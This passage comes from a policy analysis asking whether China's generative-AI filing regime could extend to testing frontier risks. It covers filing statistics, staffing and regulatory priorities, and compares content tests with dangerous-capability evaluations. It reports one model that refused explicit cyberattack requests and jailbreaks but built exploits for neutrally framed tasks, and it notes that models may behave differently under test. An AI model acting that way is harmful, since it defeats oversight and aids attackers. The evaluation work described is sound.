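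A compulsory safety policy would be a real change for China's leading developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no safety framework. All three, along with the French company Mistral, received an F for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing. The institute said the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership.

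A company may test in private. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 *South China Morning Post* report in which an unnamed source said DeepSeek evaluates its models for frontier risks. Without published methods or results, outsiders cannot tell how thorough those evaluations are.

Voluntary promises have not closed the gap. Zhang and colleagues note that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to set risk thresholds and explain what they would do if a model crossed them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies with published policies, but neither of these two nor any other developer from mainland China is among them. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also pledged in December 2024 to assess safety before release and to try to break their own models'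 safeguards. Supporters of the proposal see this record as a reason to use the filing procedure, because a company that ignored a condition of approval would not get a filing number.

Meanwhile, the Western policies that China would be copying have weakened. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a dangerous threshold, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. A legal duty on every Chinese developer would reduce competitive pressure within China, but not from American rivals.

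Zhang and colleagues accept that safety policies work best against dangers developers can foresee and measure, and that these policies depend on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies keeping their commitments. They also see a risk in combining company self-assessment with government review. Officials may impose rigid requirements ill-suited to the technology, and companies that test themselves have a reason to underreport what they find.

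## The views that it would not

People doubt that the filing procedure would carry over to frontier models for two reasons. The first is that reviewing a chatbot's answers may teach officials very little about whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or escape its developer's control. The second is the view that China could regulate frontier risks if it chose to, but that its leaders care more about growth, adoption and technological self-reliance.

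### A different skill

Nobody seems to have published the full argument about skill as a criticism of the filing regime, so it is best treated as an objection. Several scholars support parts of it, though.

The objection begins with the Chinese state's years of experience in judging online speech before chatbots arrived. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) counts more than 30 regulations on online content since 2011 and sees "a clear path dependence" in the CAC's demands on AI companies. In 2018, for example, app stores temporarily dropped Toutiao over its content, and the authorities made its owner, ByteDance, add human oversight to its algorithm. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy (2025), specialised CAC teams later audited language models with a strong focus on how often they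 answered politically sensitive questions appropriately.

The state also decides which answers are right. CSET notes that the filing standard includes guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history. If a company and an official disagree about such an answer, the official's superiors can settle the matter, but whether a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen depends on biology. A regulator who misjudges that risk may not find out until somebody has used the model to do harm, whereas a content reviewer who misses something may hear about it the same day, when a user posts the answer online.

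Companies can also do most of the work in content review. Any of them can hire people to write 2,000 questions and mark the answers, since most educated people in China know roughly which topics are sensitive. But few people can write a good test of weapons knowledge, and some of what they know is secret. The CAC can publish a list of 31 content risks, but a government that knows which steps in making a weapon are hardest has good reason not to tell hundreds of applicants. It would have to do much of the testing itself or leave it to a few trusted laboratories.

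Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe a proposal in China's non-binding guidance on frontier risks to guard against weapons misuse by keeping sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. Companies already filter their training data for the filing, so they could probably add these subjects. But officials can't determine from filtering what the finished model can do, and filtering is of little use against a model that acts outside human control.

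The methods for testing frontier models are also unsettled. Sheehan and Singer call measurement science "relatively immature" in China and around the world, and think China's evaluation of frontier risks lags behind the United States'. The filing standard relies on fixed question counts and pass marks. These took well over a year to become a national standard, and experts might abandon a dangerous-capability test in less time.

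Some Chinese experts share the general worry. Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, has argued with two co-authors that bureaucratic regulators face inherent limits in responding to rapid technological change. Zhang and colleagues report that Xue and another co-author also list the gap between technological development and governance capacity among five problems that frontier AI makes worse. Neither article seems to be about the CAC's review specifically, and the first proposes a way to match regulatory tools to types of risk, so Xue is not arguing that regulation is hopeless.

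### Whether the skill can come from elsewhere

Those who expect the capacity to carry over can reply that a regulator does not have to do the science itself. Under Zhang and colleagues' plan, developers would run the tests.

China also already has institutes that do both kinds of work. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Between them, they check for content that the government considers harmful to the national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. They can also use methods from abroad. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the Shanghai laboratory used evaluation software from Britain's AI safety institute for its frontier tests.

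This reply is convincing about running the tests, but less so about judging the results. Suppose a company reports that its model gave novices modest help with a biological task. An official would have to decide whether that is too much help and whether the company ran the study properly. The CAC could ask an institute, but it would need to know whose advice to trust, and Singer and colleagues say the quality of the institutes' evaluations is sometimes unclear.

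The objection weakens the filing record as evidence that the state already has the right people, because officials could have cleared all 1,245 services without a single biologist. It does not show that China would be unable to find such people.

### Enough capacity, other priorities

Angela Zhang argues most fully that the main obstacle is a lack of will. The Chinese state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. Because of these interests, she writes, it "lacks a strong commitment to impose strict regulation on the technology." American limits on chip exports make strict rules even less attractive, and when she wrote, harms such as job losses and discrimination did not yet seriously threaten political stability. She reads the Interim Measures mainly as a signal to investors, officials and courts that the leadership wants the industry to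 grow, which fits her account of filing as mere registration.

The same state has treated technology companies harshly when it wanted to. The Carnegie Endowment says that between 2020 and 2022, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and devastated the private tutoring industry. It also describes close control of DeepSeek in 2025. Provincial officials reportedly screened the company's potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees reportedly surrendered their passports because they had access to possible state secrets.

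A government with that much power over a leading developer could surely make it run extra tests. But the reported measures were meant to protect DeepSeek's technology and keep its staff, and were unrelated to what its models might help people do.

### How officials eased the rules

The best-documented example of economic pressure is the change to the generative AI rules between April and July 2023. The CAC exempted research and internal use and, as Angela Zhang describes, also weakened several duties.

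| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of training data and answers | Providers must ensure it | Providers must take appropriate measures |
| A model that generates illegal content | Provider must fine-tune it within three months | No deadline |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |
| Users who commit violations | Provider must suspend or end their service | Provider can warn them or limit functions instead |
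| What counts as a violation | Illegal acts and breaches of commercial or social ethics | Illegal acts only |

China was in economic trouble at the time, as growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022 and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals to soften the draft, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly for similar changes. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, signed the final text directly after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, an order that is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. The NDRC also gained a larger role in assessing how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence, and the government delayed its plans for a comprehensive AI law. "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," an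 analysis by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, states the prevailing argument in its title.

The easing continued after the Interim Measures took effect. In spring 2024, according to Bit Wise, the CAC relaxed its security assessments for companies that send data abroad. That August, Zhuang Rongwen promised a cheaper filing process. In an interview reported in Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024), he said the approved models had more than 600 million registered users and pledged to promote the industry's development as well as its security.

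Local subsidies reflect the same interest in growth, and Shenzhen's reach one million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues.

Some of this is weak evidence that growth comes first. Parts of the April draft were unworkable. An earlier Carnegie Endowment paper called its demand for "true and accurate" training data and outputs a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. Dropping a rule that nobody can follow reveals little about whether a regulator would keep a demanding but workable one. Bit Wise adds that the CAC relaxed the data-export assessments partly because officials could not keep up with the applications. In that case the state lacked capacity, contrary to the argument about priorities.

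The CAC also began its hands-on tests during this period, so the review became stricter in practice even though the written rules became looser. This suggests that economic pressure can narrow a review without ending it, at least for reviews of political content.

Another possible reason for the easing, according to the Carnegie Endowment, is that a chatbot answers one person at a time. A forbidden remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen does not spread as a viral post would, so officials may have decided they could tolerate some mistakes. That reasoning would not apply to weapons, because one answer to one person might be enough to cause a disaster.

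### Where frontier risks rank

The state may be willing to burden companies for political control, but whether it would do the same for frontier safety depends largely on how seriously it takes frontier risks. Sheehan and Singer think that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice." AI Frontiers describes frontier safety in China as "a secondary priority to AI development and economic growth."

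The design of the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, supports the same conclusion. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which test frontier models. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China abroad and does not seem set up for such testing. They think this lets China join international discussions without imposing binding safety requirements that could hold back its developers. In October 2025, the association still had no dedicated staff or budget.

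Scott Singer co-wrote all three works, so these judgments are less independent than they look. But others have reached similar conclusions. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, thought safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. Zhang and colleagues cite the Asia Society, an American think tank, which sees an implicit ranking of AI risks in Chinese policy, with information control at the top. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, ranked loss of control over highly advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

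Those who expect the capacity to carry over can answer that priorities may change much faster than institutions. The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which China loosens its rules when it feels technologically behind and tightens them when it feels strong. DeepSeek's success restored China's confidence in 2025, although the economy was still weak. If the leadership became alarmed about frontier risks, it could act through the existing filing procedure. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 issued its first framework on AI risks in 2024 and followed it with a draft plan for technical standards within four months.

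Zhang and colleagues describe a case where security concerns prevailed over the push for adoption. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of concerns about data security. Restricting OpenClaw was an easier decision than holding back a Chinese company's best model would be, since the state was only limiting what its own organisations could use.

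Dangerous-capability tests would also burden only a few developers, but those are the ones China most needs in its competition with the United States.

The timing of a change in priorities also matters, because a filing procedure that can add new tests within months is useful only if someone orders those tests early enough. Angela Zhang warns that lenient regulation could lead to AI accidents and even disasters. The University of Cologne's summary of her argument, *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, adds that by the time top policymakers could see the full extent of the harm, it might be too late to reverse it.

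### Where the three camps part

Both groups of doubters would expect to find what the written standard shows today, a filing procedure with no specific tests for dangerous capabilities. Their predictions would differ after a serious accident or a direct order from Xi Jinping. If China lacks only the will, competent tests should follow quickly. If it lacks the skill, the CAC might add the necessary forms within months and still be unable to judge the results years later. Until something of that kind happens, the disagreement between these two groups and those who expect the capacity to carry over turns on four factual questions:

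1. How much of the growth in filings comes from officials examining models closely, and how much from paperwork, lighter checks or repeated approvals of similar services?
2. How much of the knowledge, access and method that officials use to test content would they also need to test for dangerous capabilities?
3. Does the review reach the most capable models before they can do harm, including models that companies use only in-house or release for anyone to download?
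4. Is China making frontier risks part of its binding review, or leaving them to voluntary commitments and guidance?

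## Do the filing numbers show review capacity?

The CAC cleared about 20 generative AI services a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Reviews can speed up because officials have become more skilled, because there are more of them, because they check less, or because the applications have become easier to approve. The totals are consistent with all of these explanations, so telling them apart requires looking at how the reviews are done.

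### The count since 2023

The October 2026 figures below come from the latest notice by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The others come from news outlets and policy trackers, which mostly repeat earlier CAC notices. Cui (2025), *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, takes the first three totals from the CAC's report on 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* adds the number of registered applications at the end of that year. The 2025 figures are from 李芃达 (2025), *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超五亿人*, and two summaries by the regulatory news service MLex, *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The June 2026 figures are from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

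| Date | Filed services | New filings per month since the row above | Registered applications | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | 14 (from 15 August) | – | Cui |
| August 2024 | 188 | 16 | – | Cui |
| December 2024 | 302 | 29 | 105 | Cui; Digital Policy Alert |
| March 2025 | 346 | 15 | – | MLex |
| August 2025 | 538 | 38 | 263 | 李芃达 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 53 | 435 | MLex |
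| June 2026 | 988 | 40 | 598 | Yicai |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 64 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The monthly rates are approximate and are calculated as if each total were an end-of-month figure. The March 2025 total is the 439 services on file at the end of June 2025 minus the 93 new ones that MLex reports.

The yearly averages don't show how uneven the growth was. The CAC cleared about 31 services a month from April to June 2025 and 53 a month from September to December. The rate fell to 24 a month in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and rose to 63 a month from May to October. The start of 2025 was slow as well, perhaps because of the Spring Festival holiday.

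The number of approvals also depends on how many companies apply. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 probably encouraged other firms to launch chatbots, and a regulator with spare time could have approved more chatbots without getting any better at reviewing them.

But the CAC does not seem to have had time to spare. The lawyer who told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up spoke between April and June 2024, when the CAC was granting about 16 approvals a month. In September and October 2026 it granted more than four times as many per month. If the lawyer was right, the CAC either gained capacity or began to use less of it on each review.

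### How long a filing takes

Beijing has given a figure for the time a filing takes. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a short report on a city press conference, says the average there fell from four months to two. Multiplying the time per application by the approval rate gives a rough estimate of how many applications are in progress at once:

applications in progress = approvals per month × months per application

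At 20 approvals a month and four months per review, about 80 applications would have been under review at once in 2024. At 50 a month and two months per review, the 2026 figure is about 100. If other provinces still take four months, it could be closer to 200, and at the faster approval rate of September and October it could exceed 250.

The formula assumes that the queue stays the same length. It also uses only approvals, which leaves out applications that never succeed, so the true number in progress is probably higher.

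If the whole country has sped up as much as Beijing, officials now complete two and a half times as many applications per month as in 2024, with only slightly more open at once. This estimate is the best evidence in the filing numbers that capacity has grown.

It is less clear whether officials or applicants got faster. City officials credit a "one-on-one" guidance service, which they say helped 54 models through the filing and 43 products through registration. Companies that get this help probably submit complete files and models already adjusted to the standard, so they need fewer rounds of correction. GMT8 Press does not say whether the two-month average includes the time companies spend retraining their models. If it does, the average could have halved without officials examining anything more quickly. Teaching applicants what to submit is useful for any regulator, but it is a different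 skill from recognising a model that should not pass.

Beijing's workload is also smaller than the national totals suggest. The city had 216 filed models at the end of February 2026 and 279 by 19 August, according to CCTV's *北京：新增20款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), which is about 11 new filings a month. If each took two months to review, the busiest local office in the country would have had around 22 successful applications open at a time.

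### How many of the models are new

More than half of the models filed in Beijing are fine-tuned versions of models that already had a filing. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), companies developed 92 of the city's 201 filed models independently and produced the other 109 by fine-tuning.

If the same proportions held across China, only about 570 of the 1,245 filed services would be built on an independently developed model. The true number may be lower, because many of the companies that can afford to train one are in Beijing.

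Officials still have reason to examine a fine-tuned model, because further training can weaken its refusals or teach it new subjects. But the original developer has already filtered most of the training data and taught the model to refuse forbidden questions, and officials have seen an earlier version. Some of the growth in filings therefore probably comes from repeated checks on related models, which should take less effort than checking the same number of unfamiliar ones.

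Entries in the algorithm registry are spread across even more small applicants. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other organisations by November 2025, and 76% of those organisations had only one entry. The five most frequent applicants were Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaobing, which began at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Together they had 105 entries, less than 2% of the total, and DeepSeek had two.

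These figures show that the state can collect a standard form from thousands of organisations, most of them presumably filing for the first time.

### What the totals leave out

The CAC publishes only successful filings, not withdrawn or pending applications. The total of 1,245 could therefore come from a review that passes almost everyone at the first attempt, or from one that makes most companies retrain their models several times.

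The totals also provide little information about what happens after approval. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to the filing information of only one service, although 1,112 services were on file when that period began. Chinese developers update their models far more often than that. The notice may cover only some kinds of change, and officials may learn of others privately. But the published figures mainly measure how many services have passed once, so they are not evidence that the state can keep up with new versions.

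Many products also seem to reach the public without a review. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. Filed services and registered applications totaled 1,586 at the end of June 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the 14,000 may have been filed or registered but broken another rule, and others may have been very small. The campaign is good evidence that the CAC can find and act against products on a large scale, but it also suggests that the filing procedure covers only part of the market.

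The most important missing figure is the time officials spend on each model. The standard requires a company to have people check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions. An official who repeated that check at one minute per answer would need about 17 hours, or two working days. The CAC cleared 66 or 67 services a month in September and October 2026, so repeating the check for each one would take about seven full-time staff nationally.

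If officials instead spent half a day with each chatbot, two people could do the work. If a pair of specialists spent two weeks on each, the CAC would need more than 60 people. The approval count would be the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from it whether the reviews are brief or thorough. Even the middle case needs only a small team, so the growth in approvals is less impressive than it first looks.

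Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify what companies submit, but their evidence is also limited because they worked from public documents and registry entries. They acknowledge that they could not easily observe how officials check submissions or whether there are enough officials to do it, and they did not set out to judge whether the system is effective. Their doubt is a good reason not to assume that the checks are thorough, but they did not find that the checks fail.

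### Where the extra work goes

The CAC has kept part of the growth away from its own reviewers by having local offices register some products. Registration accounted for 43% of newly approved products in 2025 and 63% in September and October 2026. In those two months, local offices registered 224 applications while the CAC completed 133 filings. If all 357 had needed a full filing, the CAC's reviewers would have had more than two and a half times as many filings to complete.

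Local offices can announce registrations in large batches, as Beijing did with 106 on 19 November 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Registration resembles the risk-based sorting the CAC was reportedly considering in 2024, but it sorts products by whether their underlying model already has a filing. A recipe app and a legal advice app that call the same filed model could both use the lighter route, even though a bad answer from the legal app could do far more damage. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on the first review having found the problems that matter in every later use.

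Provincial offices do some of the review work too, because in provinces that follow Guangdong's procedure they send weak applications back before the national CAC sees them. But some offices have much more experience than others. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality counts 137 filed models in Shanghai, apparently around the end of 2025. Shanghai and Beijing, which had 201, together accounted for about 45% of the national total. The other 29 provincial-level offices in mainland China had handled an average of 14 successful filings each in more than two years. Most had probably handled fewer, since Guangdong and Zhejiang also have large technology industries.

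A reviewer in Beijing sees enough models to learn to recognize a weak one, while a reviewer in a small province may see one every few months. The national review may make up for this inexperience, but then the central CAC has to make the difficult judgments, and the local offices add less capacity than one would expect from their number.

### Staff and contractors

There seems to be no public figure for how many people at the national CAC review AI models. Local budgets give more detail, but they describe offices with many other duties. Beijing Cyberspace Administration's *中共北京市委网络安全和信息化委员会办公室2026年度部门预算信息公开* (2026) lists six duties, including online content, cybersecurity and party building in internet companies, none of which mentions AI. Shenzhen Cyberspace Administration's *2026年中共深圳市委网络安全和信息化委员会办公室部门预算* (2026) names the seven divisions of the city's main office, none of which is specific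 to AI. Shanghai Cyberspace Administration's *上海市2026年市级单位预算* (2026) reports 11 divisions and describes the office's role as managing online ideology for the city's party committee. Even a full headcount for these offices would not show how many people can test a language model.

Contractors do some of the security testing. Bit Wise's lawyers had heard that outside agencies carried out tests for the CAC, and an official tender supports this for Shanghai. The tender, *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项*, is for technical services to the city's internet office. It requires the contractor to complete at least 28 security assessments, which cover generative AI as well as online news and other new services. The contractor must also provide tools for testing large models and monitor services after launch.

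The same contract requires at least 12 person-months of work inside the office, equivalent to one full-time person for a year, answering telephone enquiries about filing and helping applicants with their documents. Shanghai's 137 filings average nearly 60 a year. If the contract ran for a year, its minimum of 28 assessments would cover less than half that number, even if the contractor used every one for a filing. Either the office's own staff or other contractors test the rest, or some services get a lighter check.

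National institutes could supply more expertise. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT) helped draft TC260's current standard. In May 2026 CNCERT announced an initiative to test the cybersecurity of AI systems, with guidance from the CAC and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). It is unclear whether either institute examines models for the filing.

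Hiring outside experts is a sensible way to expand review capacity quickly, and it may explain how the CAC cleared so many more services after 2024. The state can also specify in a contract exactly how many assessments it wants.

### When the clock started

People who say China built this capacity quickly usually count from August 2023. The CAC reused older procedures, though, so the count could also start from either of two other points.

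| Starting point | Time to the first 64 filings (December 2023) | Time to 1,245 filings (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, August 2023 | 4½ months | 3 years 2 months |
| Algorithm registry, March 2022 | 1 year 10 months | 4 years 8 months |
| Security self-assessments, November 2018 | 5 years 1 month | 7 years 11 months |

Even 2018 may be too late a starting date. Pi and colleagues point out that filing was an established practice in Chinese administration long before anyone applied it to algorithms.

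The right starting date depends on the claim. Counting from 2023 shows how quickly an experienced internet regulator can add a new test to a procedure it already runs. That took a few months, which is fast. Estimating how long a government would need to build such a regime from nothing requires counting from 2018 or earlier, which gives at least five years.

A country without existing content controls could still copy much of China's filing regime. It could require developers to test their models against a published standard and give officials access before launch, and it could issue a number that app stores must check. It could also fully review each underlying model and use a lighter procedure for products built on it. None of these measures requires censorship, and a legislature could enact most of them in one law.

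The enforcement power behind China's filing numbers is harder to copy. Pi and colleagues compare China's register with Britain's register of algorithms. The British register opened in November 2021 and became compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but by 2025 it held only about 80 records. Its total shouldn't be expected to match China's, because it covers only the government's own tools. But no regulator checks the entries, and a department that fails to submit one can still use its tool.

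One entry describes software to help two English police forces estimate the risk of future domestic abuse. According to the 2022 version, an impact assessment would follow before the forces used the tool. By 2025 nobody had added the assessment, and outsiders had to learn from other sources that the project was on hold.

A country that copied the Chinese forms without the power to delay launches might get something similar. It would also lack China's network of local internet offices, and its companies might have less experience screening what users see. The CAC began hands-on tests with no explicit legal basis, but in many countries a company could challenge such a demand in court. A new regulator in those countries would probably have to wait for a law, which could take longer than the CAC took to clear its first 64 services.

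### Data that would settle the question

The CAC must already have much of the missing information. The most useful figures it could publish are the number of applications it receives each year and the shares that pass at the first attempt, pass after changes, are abandoned or are still pending. If the share requiring changes stayed high while approvals quadrupled, it would be hard to argue that officials had simply lowered their standards. The time per filing would also be more informative if the CAC separated the days officials spent working on an application from the days the company spent on it.

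Staffing figures should include contractors and give the hours spent on an average review and the reviewers' qualifications. The CAC could also publish how often its own test results contradict a company's self-assessment. If its testers almost never disagreed with thousands of pages of self-reported results, they would probably not be checking them closely.

Outsiders can do part of this without the CAC's help, because the filed services are public. Researchers could draw random samples of chatbots approved in 2024 and in 2026, write test questions that follow the published standard, and compare how often each group gives an unacceptable answer. They could not reconstruct what officials saw before approval, because they would be testing current versions with the companies' filters switched on. But if the 2026 group did clearly worse, it would suggest that officials had sped up approvals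 by reviewing services less thoroughly.

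## Do content tests prepare a regulator to test for dangerous capabilities?

If officials had repeated the filing standard's full manual check for each of the 1,245 services on file by October 2026, they would have read more than 1.2 million answers and would know a great deal about how chatbots handle Chinese politics, discrimination and privacy. That experience would prepare them to test a model for dangerous capabilities only if the two kinds of test have enough in common.

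Two recent government evaluations of Chinese models show what dangerous-capability tests involve. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated an open-weight model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then evaluated a model from Moonshot AI in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

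| | Content test for a filing | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The share of answers that contain none of the 31 listed risks | How far a model gets with a harmful task, and whether its safeguards stop it |
| Who knows the right answer | The state, which sets the rules | In cybersecurity, a computer can often check the result; in biology, it takes specialists |
| Expertise | Readers who know the rules | Security researchers or scientists to design the tasks, and engineers to run them |
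| Time and computing | About two working days to read 1,000 answers, and very little computing | One to three weeks in these two cases, and up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt |
| What counts as failure | More than 10% bad answers | Possibly a single success at the harmful task |
| If the model behaves differently under test | Users may notice soon after launch | The test may miss the ability altogether |

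### What a frontier test involves

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own cloud servers and checked its set-up by reproducing two of the developer's published scores. Among other tests, it then ran ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark uses 16 markers to measure the model's progress. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the available markers, and the best American model in the comparison reached 57%.

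A cyber test is easier to mark than a political one, because an attack either gains control of the software or doesn't. The hard part is designing the test. Somebody has to find suitable flaws, build an environment in which a model can attack them, and notice when the model has found a shortcut that wouldn't exist in reality.

Answers to biology questions are also harder to mark. CAISI's private test of sensitive biology questions measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. So even a specialised government body has left out the part of marking that requires the most scientific knowledge, at least in this test.

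For Kimi K3, the two institutes also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, so the whole exercise could use a billion tokens, compared with one million for a thousand chatbot answers of 1,000 tokens each.

That is a thousandfold difference, but a billion tokens is not expensive for a government. They would cost about $3,500 at the $3.48 per million output tokens that CAISI (2026) lists for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The people needed are much scarcer. Britain has tried to hire them directly, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the aim as building scientific capability inside government. The report it announced, the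 AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), lists more than 40 contributors, who did not all test models but give some idea of the range of people involved.

A regulator that has prepared its tests in advance can test a frontier model quickly. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after the model's release. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after that model's launch, though it was preliminary and covered only cyber abilities. Beijing's filings take two months on average, which may include time that companies spend on corrections.

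### When a model refuses the question but does the task

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2's safeguards produced the most useful finding for comparing the two kinds of test. CAISI gave the model 30 single requests for help with cyberattacks, all with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, a form of words meant to get around refusals. CAISI then gave it ten of the ExploitBench tasks, which required many steps with software tools and came with no stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused none of them.

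The 30 requests closely resemble the filing standard's bank of questions that a model must refuse. An official who relied on such a bank would have concluded that GLM-5.2 was cautious about cyberattacks, even though the model would build an attack for anyone who described the job neutrally.

Refusing may not have been the right response. Security researchers build attacks to find out how serious a flaw is, and a model that declined all such work would be less useful to defenders. The regulator would then have to decide who may use the ability and under what supervision. Officials can't decide that by marking answers acceptable or unacceptable, because the same answer can be acceptable to give one user and dangerous to give another.

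CAISI tested the downloaded model rather than Z.ai's own chatbot, which may have extra filters. But the filing standard's 90% mark also applies to a model's unfiltered output, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

### Why a 90% pass mark suits speech rules

Under the filing standard, a company checks at least 1,000 answers by hand, and at least 90% must be acceptable. This works well for estimating how often a model gives bad answers. If each answer is treated as an independent draw, the chance of passing with exactly 1,000 answers depends on the model's true rate as follows:

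| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of at least 900 acceptable answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 92% | about 99% |
| 90% | about 53% |
| 88% | about 3% |

The test will almost certainly give the right result even for a model only two percentage points above or below the pass mark. Few product tests are this accurate with two days' work.

The same sample is nearly useless for a rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 answers. The chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 answers is

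1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a model showed a dangerous behaviour once in every 10,000 answers, assessors who sampled the normal 1,000 answers would miss it more than nine times out of ten. They would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. If it did appear in the normal sample, it would count as one of the 100 bad answers the standard allows, and the model could still pass.

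Even 9.5% is too high, because it assumes that any question might trigger the behaviour. A model that gives dangerous help only when asked about a particular pathogen will never reveal this in a test with no questions about pathogens. The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, so a company could meet every minimum without writing a question about pathogens.

An average makes sense when total harm is roughly the number of answers, times the share that are bad, times the harm each bad answer does. For most forbidden speech, each bad answer does little harm, so limiting their share is a sensible way to limit the total. If a chatbot insults a national hero once in 10,000 answers, the authorities are somewhat annoyed, and the company can add a keyword to its filter the same week. But if one answer could contribute to thousands of deaths, the acceptable share is too small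 for a sample of 1,000 to confirm.

A person trying to misuse a model can also choose which question to ask and repeat it, so a random sample of questions doesn't represent their behavior. If a harmful request succeeds on average once in 10,000 tries, someone who automates 10,000 tries has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

Kimi K3 completed the attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts, a sample so small that the true success rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The two institutes still concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, because it had just done something very similar. In a filing test, by contrast, a model that gave one unacceptable answer in ten would be exactly on the pass mark. A few attempts can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability, but even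 a very large number of failures can't rule it out.

Dangerous-capability tests use averages too. ExploitBench scores are percentages, and so are scores on the banks of biology questions that the Shanghai AI Laboratory recommends. These percentages estimate how capable a model is, and someone must decide separately how much capability is too much. The numerical limits in the filing standard show that Chinese regulators will write a number into a standard and hold companies to it. Zhang and colleagues see the limits as a precedent for deciding how much capability to allow, and as evidence of regulators' willingness to impose "capability-based AI safety standards". That reads too much into the limits, because they concern what a model says in ordinary use, and a very capable model and a very weak one can both score 90%.

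### The effect of political controls

The filing regime would be a poor model if companies could pass without changing how their products behave. Studies of the products' political answers suggest that companies do change this behavior.

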